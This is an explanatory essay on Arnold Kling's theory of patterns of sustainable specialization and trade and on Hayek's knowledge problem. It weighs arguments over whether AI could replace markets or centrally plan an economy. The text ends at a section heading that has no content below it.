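# Arnold Kling's economics of specialization and knowledge, and how it shapes his view of AI

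## Kling's account of the economy

Arnold Kling is an American economist and newsletter writer. He holds that specialization is the central fact about a modern economy, meaning that each person or firm does a narrow range of tasks and gets nearly everything else by trade. This idea and Friedrich Hayek's work on how markets use knowledge underlie his unorthodox account of recessions, his distrust of expert economic management and, more recently, his claim that artificial intelligence cannot plan an economy.

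Kling received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1980 and spent the next six years as a staff economist at the Federal Reserve Board, which heads the US central bank. He then modelled interest-rate and credit risk at the mortgage company Freddie Mac. He left in 1994 to start Homefair.com, one of the first commercial sites on the web, which he sold in 1999. His books include *Crisis of Abundance*, on health care, and *The Three Languages of Politics*, on how progressives, conservatives and libertarians frame political questions differently. He now writes the newsletter *In My Tribe*. He writes in *Specialization and Trade* (Kling, 2016) that he had lost interest in macroeconomics, the study of overall output and employment, until the crisis of 2008, which involved the housing finance industry he had worked in.

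### Specialization in place of scarcity and choice

Kling begins the book with the example of a bowl of cereal. To make it from scratch, you would have to grow the grain using tools you had made from metal, which you would have to find and mine with machinery you had also built. The cereal factory needs managers, finance staff and machines, and other factories make those machines from materials that other people mine and ship. The milk, bowl, spoon and refrigerator each require a similar chain of work. Most of the people involved don't know that their work contributes to anyone's breakfast.

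Textbooks usually define economics as the study of scarcity and choice. In a blog post, *Preview of My New Book*, Kling (2016) gave two reasons for giving those ideas less emphasis. The first is that they focus attention on dividing a fixed pie, when the growth of the pie matters more. The second is that teachers explain them with a choice between two activities, which obscures the millions of tasks in a real economy.

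One of the two standard concepts Kling keeps is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up to obtain something. If someone plays a video game for an hour when they would otherwise have gone hiking, the opportunity cost is the value of the hike. Only that person can judge what the hike was worth, so the cost is partly subjective. Every stage of production involves such costs.

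Comparative advantage means being able to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than others, even if they are better at it. Kling's example is a surgeon who mows lawns faster than the worker she might hire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lawn takes her one hour and him two, and that she can earn $500 an hour in surgery while he can earn $20 an hour elsewhere. Mowing would cost her $500 in lost earnings and him $40, so both are better off if she operates and pays him any fee between $40 and $500 to mow.

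Kling thinks comparative advantage, the textbook explanation of specialization, is incomplete. His fictional Cheryl programs a bank's system for tracking mortgage payments. She has a comparative advantage over the bank's tellers in programming, but she also knows this particular system and the vocabulary of mortgages, and she works at an early stage of production whose output nobody buys directly. Her work loses value if the bank drops the system, more if the bank closes, and still more if the whole mortgage-servicing industry consolidates. Because the value of such work depends on arrangements among people the worker has never met, Kling expects displaced workers to have trouble finding new roles.

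He blames the neglect of all this on a style of economics that grew up at MIT after the Second World War. The US Department of Defense paid for much of the early graduate programme, and the typical wartime problem was constrained optimization, such as finding the best mix of tanks and aircraft to build with a limited supply of steel and rubber. Led by Paul Samuelson, whose textbook dominated the 1950s and 1960s, economists applied the same mathematics to households, firms and then the whole economy. Kling calls the result the "GDP factory", an imaginary plant in which every worker does the same job and makes the same product. In this model, total spending acts as a gas pedal, and economists can advise the government on how hard to press it. Kling prefers to compare the economy to a rainforest, which evolves and has no controls.

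One of Kling's examples is the annuity, a contract under which an insurer might take $300,000 and pay out $30,000 a year for life. In a large mathematical literature, economists advise retired people to turn most or all of their savings into annuities, but few people buy them. Kling believed the models until relatives asked him for advice. He then noticed that an old person may suddenly need a large sum for care, that spouses and children already insure one another against a long life, and that an annuity is of little use to someone in a nursing home with nothing to spend it on. He admits that a modeller could add each of these facts, but he complains that economists draw strong conclusions without them.

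In his review *Arnold Kling's "Specialization and Trade, A Re-Introduction to Economics"*, the economist Dirk Niepelt finds this portrayal of the profession too harsh. He replies that modern macroeconomic models start from individual decisions and include expectations and frictions, and that researchers use them to understand mechanisms, without promising that they can be used to control the economy. He would direct the criticism at forecasters and policy advisers who take a simple model at face value. This defence fits the annuity case badly, because there three academics drew a policy conclusion from a model. Thomas Davidoff, Jeffrey Brown and Peter Diamond suggested in the *American Economic Review* in 2005 that some compulsory annuitization might raise welfare.

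### How a pattern forms and ends

Kling replaces the GDP factory with the pattern of sustainable specialization and trade (PSST), an arrangement of specialized tasks and exchanges that lasts because its participants can cover their costs. "Sustainable" here means profitable. He presented the idea to academic readers in *PSST* (2011) and gave a fuller version in *Patterns of Sustainable Specialization and Trade* (2012) for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London.

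A pattern starts as somebody's guess. The founders of Gian-Tony's, an Italian restaurant in Kling's home town of St Louis, weighed their skills and the likely customers and costs, and took the risk. Nobody ordered them to open it, or ordered a farmer to grow tomatoes for it. The prices the founders faced already reflected other people's plans, because a cook's wage or the price of a crate of tomatoes depends on what other kitchens would pay.

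The founders learn whether they guessed well by comparing revenue with costs. If customers pay more for the meals than all the inputs cost, the restaurant is turning those inputs into something that people value more than the alternatives. The costs must include opportunity costs, which ordinary accounts leave out. If the baseball star Mike Trout spent a summer running a business that reported $100,000 in profit, he would have made a large economic loss because he gave up a salary of millions.

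Profit attracts imitators and money for expansion. When soybeans pay better than corn, for example, some corn growers switch. A profitable arrangement can start losing money because an input becomes more expensive when someone finds a better use for it, because tastes change, or because a rival discovers a cheaper method. The firm then has to cut its costs or eventually close, and its workers must find a place in another pattern. Kling sums up this cycle as experimentation, evaluation and evolution. He thinks markets run it better than governments do because a business that keeps making mistakes runs out of money.

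In Kling's account, planning takes place inside firms. The owner of Gian-Tony's, for example, tells one assistant to cut vegetables and another to make pasta. According to Kling, a firm can buy work from outside when people can put a separate price on it, but a manager has to direct work whose value depends on how it combines with other tasks.

The profit test is only as reliable as the prices it uses. A factory that pollutes a river without paying for the damage can look sustainable while making its neighbours worse off. Niepelt says he would probably see such failures, and a case for corrective taxes, more often than Kling does. Kling accepts that a central authority is likely to manage urban sanitation and air quality better than individuals can. His definition also rules out government jobs from the start. He writes that they are not self-sustaining because taxpayers must support them,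 so a public school fails the test however long it has existed and however much its town values it.

### Recessions as a search for new patterns

In Keynesian accounts of recessions, total spending falls short of what the economy can produce, firms lay people off, and the remedy is to restore spending. Kling objects that this assumes everyone already knows how to organize production. On a building site with no general contractor, even willing workers would stand idle because nobody had worked out who should do what. A national economy never has a general contractor, so workers wait while entrepreneurs search for arrangements that work.

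Economists usually use "structural unemployment" to mean a mismatch between the skills of the unemployed and the requirements of vacant jobs. In Kling's version, the jobs do not exist yet, so in his 2012 paper he treats all unemployment as structural. In the 2016 book, he accepts that some people are out of work because they ask for too high a wage or have not found an existing opening, but he considers these problems less important than the discovery of new jobs.

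The process usually goes well. Kling cites government figures showing that about four million American workers left or lost their jobs each month, and about the same number found one. The two numbers typically differed by less than 5 percent, and economists called the job market very weak if the net loss was 200,000 a month for several months in a row. On this view, a recession is a modest imbalance between the millions of workers who leave or lose jobs and those who find them.

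Kling's statistical evidence is about which jobs disappear in recessions. In those of 1970, 1973–75 and 1980–82, job losses among makers of durable goods, such as cars and appliances, accounted for essentially the whole fall in employment. That fits the familiar story in which firms with unsold stock lay workers off temporarily and later recall them. In 2007–09, durable goods accounted for only 1.5 million of the 7.8 million jobs lost. Output also recovered long before employment did after each of the last three recessions he examined, and relatively few workers returned to their old jobs.

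These facts are consistent with Kling's theory, but they also fit other explanations. His tables show the durable goods sector's share of jobs falling from 14 percent in the 1970s to about 7 percent in the 2000s, so its share of job losses was bound to fall somewhat. A general drop in spending could also cause job losses in services, especially after a financial crisis.

It is harder to explain why so many patterns fail at once, when some fail every day. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the blog post announcing the paper (Kling 2012), and the paper raises it too. The paper explains the timing by changes in technology. When a general-purpose invention such as the small electric motor or the Internet arrives, firms first experiment with it, hiring people but gaining little productivity. Later, productivity rises, efficient adopters drive out laggards that employed more people, and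 unemployment jumps. In the last phase, entrepreneurs build new industries around the spare labour. Kling matches these phases to the 1920s, the 1930s and the years after the Second World War, and concedes that this is something of a "just-so" story.

Farmers and farm labourers fell from 33 percent of the American workforce in 1910 to under 15 percent in 1950, as tractors replaced workers. Kling asks how anyone could have kept full employment through this change, when the jobs of 1929 were disappearing and the jobs of 1950 depended on highways and high-school graduates that did not yet exist. This may help explain why recovery from the Depression took so long, but a decline spread over forty years does not explain why employment collapsed in about four.

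Kling needs finance to explain why jobs disappear suddenly, and he came to give it more weight. The 2012 paper treats financial distress partly as a by-product of the real adjustment. In the 2016 book, Kling writes that no two recessions are exactly alike, and he gives manias and crashes a much larger role. During a boom, people feel richer than they are, and businesses form to serve that illusory wealth. The boom also hides the decline of jobs that were already disappearing. When asset prices and trust in lenders fall, both groups of jobs fail at once. Kling traces the initial idea for his theory to the economist Tyler Cowen, who described the 2008 crisis as a "dual" of the problem that defeats socialist planners. A planning board cannot process all the information it needs to run an economy, and a market's decentralized adjustment can similarly be overwhelmed when too much changes too fast.

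Niepelt replies that mainstream economics already contains the elements of Kling's account. Models of growth and innovation include creative destruction, in which new firms displace old ones, and the standard model of the labour market includes constant turnover and job search. He judges the difference to be one "of degree rather than substance", though he grants that the standard model does little to explain the turnover. He is right that mainstream models include these elements, but the disagreement over policy is wider than his phrase suggests. Kling sees little reason to believe that deficit spending or easier money helps at all. In his view, if the new jobs have yet to be discovered, more spending does not lead anyone to discover them, and it may prop up patterns of specialization that ought to end.

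Kling's doubts about monetary policy start from a textbook identity,

$$M \times V = P \times Y,$$

where $M$ is the quantity of money, $V$ its velocity (how often it changes hands in a year), $P$ the price level and $Y$ real output. Nobody measures $V$ directly. Statisticians calculate it as $PY/M$, so the equation balances whatever happens. It becomes a theory only if $V$ is stable or predictable, and Kling doubts that it is for any kind of money the central bank can control. He regards the Federal Reserve as one large bank among many, a view that he says few other economists share.

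His conclusion about stimulus does not follow from the rest, however. Kling's blog post compares the economy to a Rubik's Cube, and another reader proposed that money is the lubricant, which doesn't solve the cube but makes it easier to turn. Recessions could involve both a search for new patterns and a shortage of spending that makes the search harder, and nothing in Kling's evidence rules this out. He does not expect a decisive test. He argues that economists work with "interpretive frameworks", which they can compare for plausibility but seldom refute, because many causes act at once and nobody can rerun a recession. This limit applies to PSST as well as to Keynesian economics.

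### Hayek on knowledge

Kling's account of entrepreneurs draws on an argument by the Austrian-British economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992). In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has all the data needed to work out the best use of society's resources. He thought economists were wrongly trying to solve the problem as if one mind did. If one mind knew all the resources, techniques and everyone's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. The rate at which one good can substitute for another would have to be the same in all their uses, because otherwise moving some of a good from one use to another would bring a gain.

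Knowledge is dispersed, and each person holds only a small part of it. Hayek meant knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. A shipper earns his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. Hayek argued that such facts are as useful to society as scientific knowledge, and that they go out of date quickly, so the person on the spot has to be free to act on them.

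That person also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek argued that the price system provides this information. Suppose that a source of tin dries up, or that somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises. Users economize on tin, and some switch to substitutes, which become more expensive in turn. People who have never heard of the original event adjust in the right direction, and they don't need to know whether supply fell or demand rose. Hayek's point was that the market reaches this solution without any one mind having all the information, though he conceded that such a mind might, "just conceptually", have reached the same one.

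The 1945 paper is mostly about using knowledge that somebody already has. Hayek (2002), *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, describes competition as a way of finding out facts that nobody knows beforehand, including which things are worth producing at all. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner, and Hayek argues that competition between firms is likewise worth its considerable cost because its results are unknown. This is the part of Hayek's work closest to PSST, since Kling's entrepreneurs are looking for jobs and products that nobody can yet list.

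Hayek accepted that where competition is useful, no observer knows which facts it ought to find, so no one can measure how many it missed. He thought one could only compare societies that rely on competition with those that do not, and that the former had clearly done better. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, the economist Ulrich Witt (2013) used the same unpredictability to criticize Hayek's position. If no one can foresee what innovation will bring, Witt argued, its benefit to the common good is also ambiguous, and free-market liberals have weaker grounds for rejecting redistribution and environmental concerns outright.

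Kling credits Hayek's 1945 paper with the point about tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words or data. The attribution is loose, and the word "tacit" does not occur in the paper. Hayek did write there that local knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", but his reason was that statisticians must lump together things that differ in place and quality. The owner of an idle machine, for example, has local knowledge but could describe the machine well if someone asked in time. Hayek comes closer to tacit knowledge when he mentions in passing how much people learn on the job after their formal training, and how they rely on rules whose meaning they do not understand.

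The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy and who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. Hayek's 1968 lecture is much closer to this idea. He says there that a person's useful skills consist largely of an ability to detect certain conditions, rather than knowledge he could recite in detail or report to a government agency, and that he can use this ability effectively only once the market has shown what people want and how urgently. A footnote in the lecture cites Polanyi, but for the comparison of scientific research with economic competition in an earlier book, *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Kling's point is therefore a fair reading of Hayek's work as a whole, but he attributes it to the wrong paper. The distinction matters in practice because a planner with fast enough reporting could in principle learn about the idle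 machine, but no reporting system can collect a skill that its owner can't describe.

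## Why Kling thinks no computer can plan an economy

Central planning means that one authority, rather than markets, decides what an economy produces and who gets it. Kling considered whether AI could do this in *Not Even Artificial Intelligence Can Make Central Planning Work*, a June 2024 essay in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, titled *Wicked Problems Remain* in print. A wicked problem is a social problem with many entangled causes, no agreed definition and no way to test all the possible remedies. Kling's examples include climate change, substance abuse, health care systems and economic performance.

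A government with thirty policies that it can switch on or off has $2^{30}$ possible combinations, over a billion, and it can test only one at a time on a real country. A computer can list them all, but the list does not show how each would turn out. Markets don't test every combination either, so calling a problem "wicked" is not in itself a reason to prefer them. Kling's reasons for preferring markets come from his account of knowledge and costs.

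### The inference Kling attacks

Kling thinks many advocates of planning reason that chatbots have absorbed an enormous amount of data, that large amounts of data produce knowledge, and that this knowledge will enable computers to plan the economy. He names nobody who argues exactly this. The advocates he cites are John Thornhill, who wrote a 2017 *Financial Times* column on big data and the planned economy, and the entrepreneur Jack Ma, whom Thornhill quoted. Both spoke years before ChatGPT. They saw planning as an information-processing problem that bigger computers might solve, and that view doesn't require a chatbot to understand anything.

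Kling points out that the Soviet Union fell partly because its planned economy could not keep up with the West. Soviet planners had feeble computers by today's standards, however, so their failure cannot settle what a modern machine could do. That has to rest on Kling's theoretical argument, which has five premises (the numbering is not his):

1. Chatbots match patterns in text without absorbing the knowledge that the text contains.
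2. Some knowledge is tacit or dispersed.
3. Some knowledge does not exist until people choose at market prices or somebody tries a new product.
4. All costs are opportunity costs, and only trade reveals them.
5. Without profit and loss, a planner cannot see its own mistakes.

### Pattern matching

Kling describes two ways of putting a skill into software. Programmers can write down the rules an expert can state, or they can have the computer search past cases for regularities, which he calls pattern matching. For chess, the first method means coding formulas that weigh the features of a position, and the second means giving the computer a large database of games so it can recognize positions that tend to win. People use both methods, as when a hiker flinches at something shaped like a snake, then looks again and reasons that it is a stick.

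His other example is loan underwriting, the decision whether to lend to a particular applicant. Under the first method, programmers specify how an experienced loan officer would judge a history of late credit-card payments. Under the second, the computer analyzes a large sample of approved loans to find what distinguished the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. According to an author's note in one of his 1990s papers, Kling designed Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system.

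The two methods competed in the American mortgage market of the 1990s. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) compares lenders that adopted Freddie Mac's system, which used statistical rules, with lenders that adopted Fannie Mae's early software, which mostly automated existing manual guidelines. Lenders tended to pick the system of whichever company they already sold loans to, so the choice had little to do with local conditions. Freddie Mac's system increased lending at high loan-to-income ratios by about 10 percent. House prices rose an additional 1.8 percent over three years where the market share of its adopters was one standard deviation higher. Automation cut the average processing time by only about four days. Pattern matching therefore changed both how much people could borrow and the house prices on which future defaults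 would partly depend.

Kling's version of the example also implies a limit that he does not spell out. A sample of approved loans does not show how the rejected applicants would have done, and nobody can find out until a lender takes the risk of lending to them.

He extends the idea of pattern matching to language, comparing a chatbot's words to small squares of coloured cloth. The chatbot has learned which squares tend to appear near each other, and it lays them down one at a time in a sequence that makes sense to a human reader. Kling is impressed by how well this works. He wanted to grade essays by computer on how well they address differing points of view. Programming this would have taken him months, but he got ChatGPT to do it after a few hours of refining prompts. He calls the ability to instruct a computer in plain English a "superpower".

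As evidence that chatbots lack the knowledge in their texts, Kling cites a faulty summary that ChatGPT gave when he asked it for his views on the causes of the 2008 financial crisis. He had written several papers on the subject, but the summary included explanations that other economists favour and he does not. Kling's own study, *Not What They Had in Mind*, covers housing policy, capital regulation, industry structure, innovation and monetary policy, and in a later encyclopedia entry, *The 2008 Financial Crisis*, he writes that no narrative of the crisis has proven definitive. Many rival accounts share the same vocabulary, so a program that reproduces common associations between words could easily mix them up.

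Kling concludes that the chatbot identifies word patterns without knowing what the words mean. The anecdote is good evidence that the chatbot was unreliable at this task, but weak evidence about why, because a hurried student who understood every word could make the same mistake. Kling also doesn't say which version of ChatGPT he used, or whether he gave it the papers to read.

He returned to the question in 2026, in the newsletter post *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*. Cowen had just published a monograph. According to the blog post *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), its last chapter is about what will replace marginalism, the economist's habit of analysing choices by the costs and benefits of a little more or a little less. Cowen argues that in finance "theory-less" machine learning already predicts returns better than traditional portfolio theory. Kling replies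 that marginalism is an exercise in logic, whereas large language models are "only logical by accident". He calls them "pattern-centric", meaning that the patterns they find will often, but not always, look logical to us. He resists what he calls the "savant memorizing the encyclopedia" picture of AI as a student who reads and digests content.

This sounds like the 2024 premise, but Kling now concedes more. In the *Reason* essay, he wrote that chatbots had not absorbed the knowledge in their texts. In the 2026 post, he says they are "developing knowledge", though in a different way from economists, and that their search for patterns often works for writing software even though it does not follow a software engineer's logic. He adds that everyone, including AI researchers, struggles to describe how the models work. To find out how Cowen thinks about AI, he questioned the AI tool that came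 with the monograph and worked from its summary. ChatGPT had failed at this kind of task when the views were Kling's own.

Since 2024, language models have become able to carry out long programming tasks, writing code, running it and correcting their own errors. If the finished program works, its users have little reason to care whether the model produced it by logic or by patterns. The premise is still a good reason to check models' output, because they can fail in ways a careful logician would not, but it doesn't show that planning an economy is impossible.

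### Knowledge that is hard to record

Kling defines tacit information as information that nobody will ever articulate in a form that a computer can take in, so his claim about tacit knowledge is partly a prediction about technology. The mortgage market offers an early, limited counterexample. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that in 1993 the lender Countrywide introduced a system whose designers had developed its rules by observing expert underwriters' decisions. The experts did not have to explain everything they knew. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect powerful AI to codify much more of this local knowledge.

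Some people who share Kling's conclusion rest it mainly on this premise. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines, citing Hayek, wrote that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and privately held. The economist Donald Boudreaux, writing as DBx on the blog *Cafe Hayek*, quoted the statement with approval and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can (DBx 2026). The comparison is too quick because AI, unlike an abacus, may be able to learn a skill by watching someone use it. If it can, an argument that depends on tacit knowledge gets weaker as AI improves.

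### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Kling's better argument is that some of the information a planner needs does not exist yet. He writes that you may be unable to articulate your own preferences between two goods until you face a choice at market prices. A computer also cannot know how consumers will respond to a new product or how an invention will change production. This argument applies even to a machine that understands every text and has recorded every skill. "Even if a computer possessed all of present knowledge", he argues, it could not replace what Hayek called the market's discovery procedure.

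Kling recalls that around 1995 many people, including him, expected the World Wide Web to quickly disrupt education and the real estate market, which had still not happened by 2024. Nobody was predicting podcasts or real-time driving directions.

Kling's example at the time was Apple's Vision Pro, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's surroundings. It went on sale in February 2024 at $3,499, and Kling wrote that no one knew how people would use it or whether it would succeed. It did not succeed, even against a reduced sales target. Apple had first aimed to sell a million in twelve months, but cut that projection to under 400,000 before the launch because its complex design was hard to manufacture (Fortune, 2023). By January 2026 total sales had reached only 390,000, according to *Financial Times* figures in *Apple scales back marketing and production of Vision Pro* (TechCentral.ie,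 2026). Apple then cut about 100 jobs from the group behind the headset, and *Apple's Vision Pro Layoffs Were Broader Than First Reported* (Charlton, 2026) describes further cuts elsewhere in the company. *Apple's Next Vision Pro On 'Life Support' As Meta Raises The Stakes* (Velasco, 2026) relays a Bloomberg journalist's claim that many stores fail to sell even one in a given month.

This fits Kling's view, though one failure is modest support for it. Plenty of people could have guessed that a $3,499 headset would sell badly, and a better forecaster than Apple might have predicted the sales figure correctly. Under Kling's premise, forecasts can be right, but nobody can confirm one until buyers decide whether to give up $3,499 worth of other things. A survey asking people whether they liked the headset would not have shown whether they would make that trade.

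### Costs and mistakes

Kling writes that it is impossible to know the cost of a good until people trade it. Taken literally, this is too strong. Suppose a planner has $R$ tonnes of copper to divide between wiring, $x$, and pipes, $y$, and suppose a function $U(x,y)$ measures how much people value the result. If it is worth making some of each, the best division satisfies

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial U}{\partial y}=\lambda, \qquad x+y=R,$$

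which is the condition Hayek gave for a single mind with all the data, applied to copper. The number $\lambda$ is the value of one more tonne, and so it is the opportunity cost of using a tonne anywhere. A computer can solve very large problems of this form, and no trade has to take place.

A planner has to get $U$ from somewhere. If people work out what they want partly by choosing, and if some of the goods that belong in the function haven't been invented yet, then no one can supply it. Kling's premise about costs therefore holds only because the knowledge needed to specify $U$ is missing, and people produce that knowledge through trade.

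Kling also overstates how much a planner would miss. He says that without prices, profits and losses, a planner's computer "will not even be aware of the mistakes that it makes", but a planner can see queues, empty shelves and warehouses full of unwanted boots. It would miss less visible mistakes. People may gladly take every pair of boots a factory makes, even though the leather and labour would have been worth more to them in some other use. In a market, that factory runs at a loss because other users bid up the price of leather and labour.

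Losses also force a firm to change, whatever its managers believe. Kling saw this at Freddie Mac. As he recalled on Econlib (2008), his department's model already rated loans on apartment buildings as risky, and the division that made those loans complained bitterly about the charges that followed. Defaults turned out much worse than the model had predicted or the managers had expected, because the division was lending to slumlords who took the cash, let the buildings rot and handed over the keys. Two senior executives nearly lost their jobs over the losses, and the company became far more cautious.

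### The argument without its first premise

Suppose Kling is wrong about chatbots and a future model understands everything anyone has written. The first two steps of the inference he attacks would hold, since the model would have absorbed the data and gained knowledge from it. The third step would still fail, because the planner would know what people had recorded about the past but would need them to choose between goods at a price, try new products, and give up activities that used more than they yielded. It could arrange all this, but only by running something very like a market.

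Kling's argument still supports the conclusion that greater intelligence alone would not let a central computer replace markets across a whole economy. This is narrower than the essay's opening claim that some social problems will remain wicked however far computer science advances. Kling lists climate change among those problems, but his premises about prices don't show that AI could not help a government deal with it. His argument is also compatible with AI improving planning inside firms, or forecasting demand well enough that fewer products fail. If a machine could predict people's choices almost perfectly, the market would have much less to discover, and Kling doesn't estimate how close to that a machine could get.

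Kling allows that AI could improve simulations of economic policy. In agent-based modelling, researchers create many artificial "characters", have them interact under rules that mimic a policy or an institution, and compare the results under different rules. Kling thinks the method has had limited value so far because it is hard to create characters that vary along many dimensions. The technology behind chatbots could supply thousands of richer ones. He calls the likely improvement "incremental, not revolutionary", and says it would not enable a central computer to allocate resources.

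That judgment follows from his other premises, because simulated shoppers can only have preferences that somebody gave them or that a model inferred from past behaviour. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues still use a small sample of human choices to correct the biases in a language model's simulated choices. For a product that no one has yet had the chance to buy, there are no human choices to use for this correction.

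## Whether AI could gather the knowledge that markets gather

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig make the most developed case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. They argue that local managers have kept control of many decisions because only those managers knew their own shops, customers and machines. AI can record much of that knowledge, send it to headquarters and process more of it than any human head office could. They therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers. They do not cite Kling, and their model describes a firm, whereas his conclusion is about a whole economy.

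### The café and its head office

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. Each manager can put effort into things that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Her effort depends on how much of the gain she expects to keep, which depends on who owns the café.

The parties divide the income by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when the parties join in random order. A manager joins before headquarters half the time, and then she works alone. She joins after headquarters but before the other manager one time in six, and after both one time in three.

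Let $v$ be what a little more of her effort adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. Working alone in a café she owns, she would get a fraction $\alpha$ of that. If headquarters controls both cafés and can coordinate them, her effort is worth $\lambda v$, with $\lambda$ at least 1. Owning her café gives her an incentive of $v/6 + \alpha v/2$, while central ownership gives her $\lambda v/6$, because without a café she can earn nothing alone. (The one-in-three case is the same either way.) Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if

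$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager working alone could get a fifth of $v$, for example, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60 percent.

Hayek's argument applies when a manager cannot pass on what she knows. Headquarters may own the second café, but that café is useless in a deal with the first manager alone, because only the second manager knows how to run it. The gain from coordination then no longer affects the comparison, and the managers should own the cafés. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own it along with the café, and the condition above applies again.

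Headquarters must also be able to handle all this information. With $N$ similar managers and a headquarters that can process only $\bar K$ cafés, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{\bar K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With 100 cafés and $\alpha = 0.2$, a headquarters that can process ten of them needs $\lambda$ above about 12, while one that can process all 100 needs $\lambda$ above only about 1.2.

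The historical examples fit this pattern. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and its central staff decided what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Most of this happened before language models existed, so it is evidence about older information technology and only suggestive about AI.

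Brynjolfsson had argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that people with indispensable knowledge can command higher incomes and a say in decisions, and that making this knowledge transferable allows power to concentrate. His paper with Hitzig adds that large firms can lobby more effectively, that AI companies may come to control what the public reads, and that people may have less reason to invest in their own education.

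The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while its manual already spells out many local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting and stock control that once required a large company, and the owner might then leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can lead to decentralization in this way, but they expect centralization to prevail where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

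Goldfarb also doubts that this model supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. That doubt is justified, because the model takes the value of the output as given. It can be used to work out who should own the oven, but it leaves out customers' decisions about whether a cake is worth its price, and Kling's better argument is about those decisions.

### Planning alongside markets

In *AI and Political Economy*, Robson and Tosi quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who claims that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals. The economist Daron Acemoglu disagrees. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, he calls "AI socialism" only a superficial critique of Hayek, because Hayek was concerned with adapting to change and creating information as well as processing it. Acemoglu also objects that a government with enough information may misuse it. Stalin had enough to feed Ukraine in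 the early 1930s, but he used it to extract grain while five million people starved.

Acemoglu worries more about whether markets will stay decentralized. Large companies were leading AI development, and he could imagine much of humanity getting its information from one model. He concludes that governments may need to regulate to preserve the decentralization Hayek valued, which is the opposite of the lesson about regulation usually drawn from Hayek.

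The computer scientist Spyridon Samothrakis does want a planning institution, but he is frank about what computers cannot do for it. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, starts from the input–output equation behind many socialist proposals,

$$x = Ax + d,$$

where $x$ is the total output of each product, $A$ records how much of each product goes into making the others, and $d$ is what final users want. If making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel, for example, delivering 80 tonnes to users requires an output of 100. Soviet planners spent months balancing such quantities by hand. Modern computers can solve enormous versions, but the equation covers only products that somebody has already invented. A planner who used the figures for 2023 would, after much effort, have "a perfect 2023 economy" in 2030.

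Samothrakis therefore proposes a public institution that works alongside the market and concentrates on goods with many uses, such as tools and processed materials. People would make more of the final products themselves, at home or in cooperatives, so the planner would not need to predict exactly what they want. Citizens chosen by lot would help run the institution, and its other staff would serve for five to seven years. He has not tested the idea and suggests starting with small settlements. By Kling's reasoning, households that milled their own flour and roasted their own coffee would give up some of the benefits of specialization.

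### Can machines capture tacit knowledge?

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, which replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, concedes that self-driving cars now perform very well. Driving used to be a standard example of tacit knowledge, the kind that nobody could put into words, and Polanyi said that no schooling in theory could replace a driver's skill. Samothrakis treated self-driving cars as the typical failure of AI and thought machine learning had so far failed to capture tacit knowledge, but that judgment is out of date.

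Cosmos Institute argues that social judgment is different. Its example is a bank manager who senses something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, but somebody has to choose what to record, and might keep the transcript but leave out the handshake. The institute also argues that the model would not detect when its categories had stopped fitting the situation. This is a weakness, but the manager misses things too, and a bank can check both her judgments and the model's against whether borrowers later repay.

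A better objection is that someone has to select knowledge, organize it and keep it up to date for headquarters to use it. cpwalker, who works in legal AI, observes in the essay *Context Engineering* that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig skip this work by treating knowledge as either available only to a manager or fully usable at headquarters. Suppose a startup accepted risky contract terms for three years because it was desperate for sales. A model that learns from all the startup's contracts will treat those terms as normal unless a lawyer who remembers the period corrects it. cpwalker admits that the argument would fail if experts could train models to capture judgment that is specific to one firm and changes quickly.

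In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (2024), the economist Sinclair Davidson starts from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people rely on rules of thumb because their information, time and mental capacity are limited. Davidson accepts that AI eases the limits on memory and calculation, but he denies that it can handle real uncertainty, partly because he holds that language models cannot generalize beyond their training data. He took that claim from a 2023 paper, and it fits poorly with models that now write and correct long programs nobody had written before.

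The evidence on this question favours Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Machines can learn at least some skills that people have but cannot describe, though training them costs money and what they learn can go out of date. Kling's claim that nobody will ever put tacit knowledge into a form computers can use looks too strong.

### Do preferences exist before people choose?

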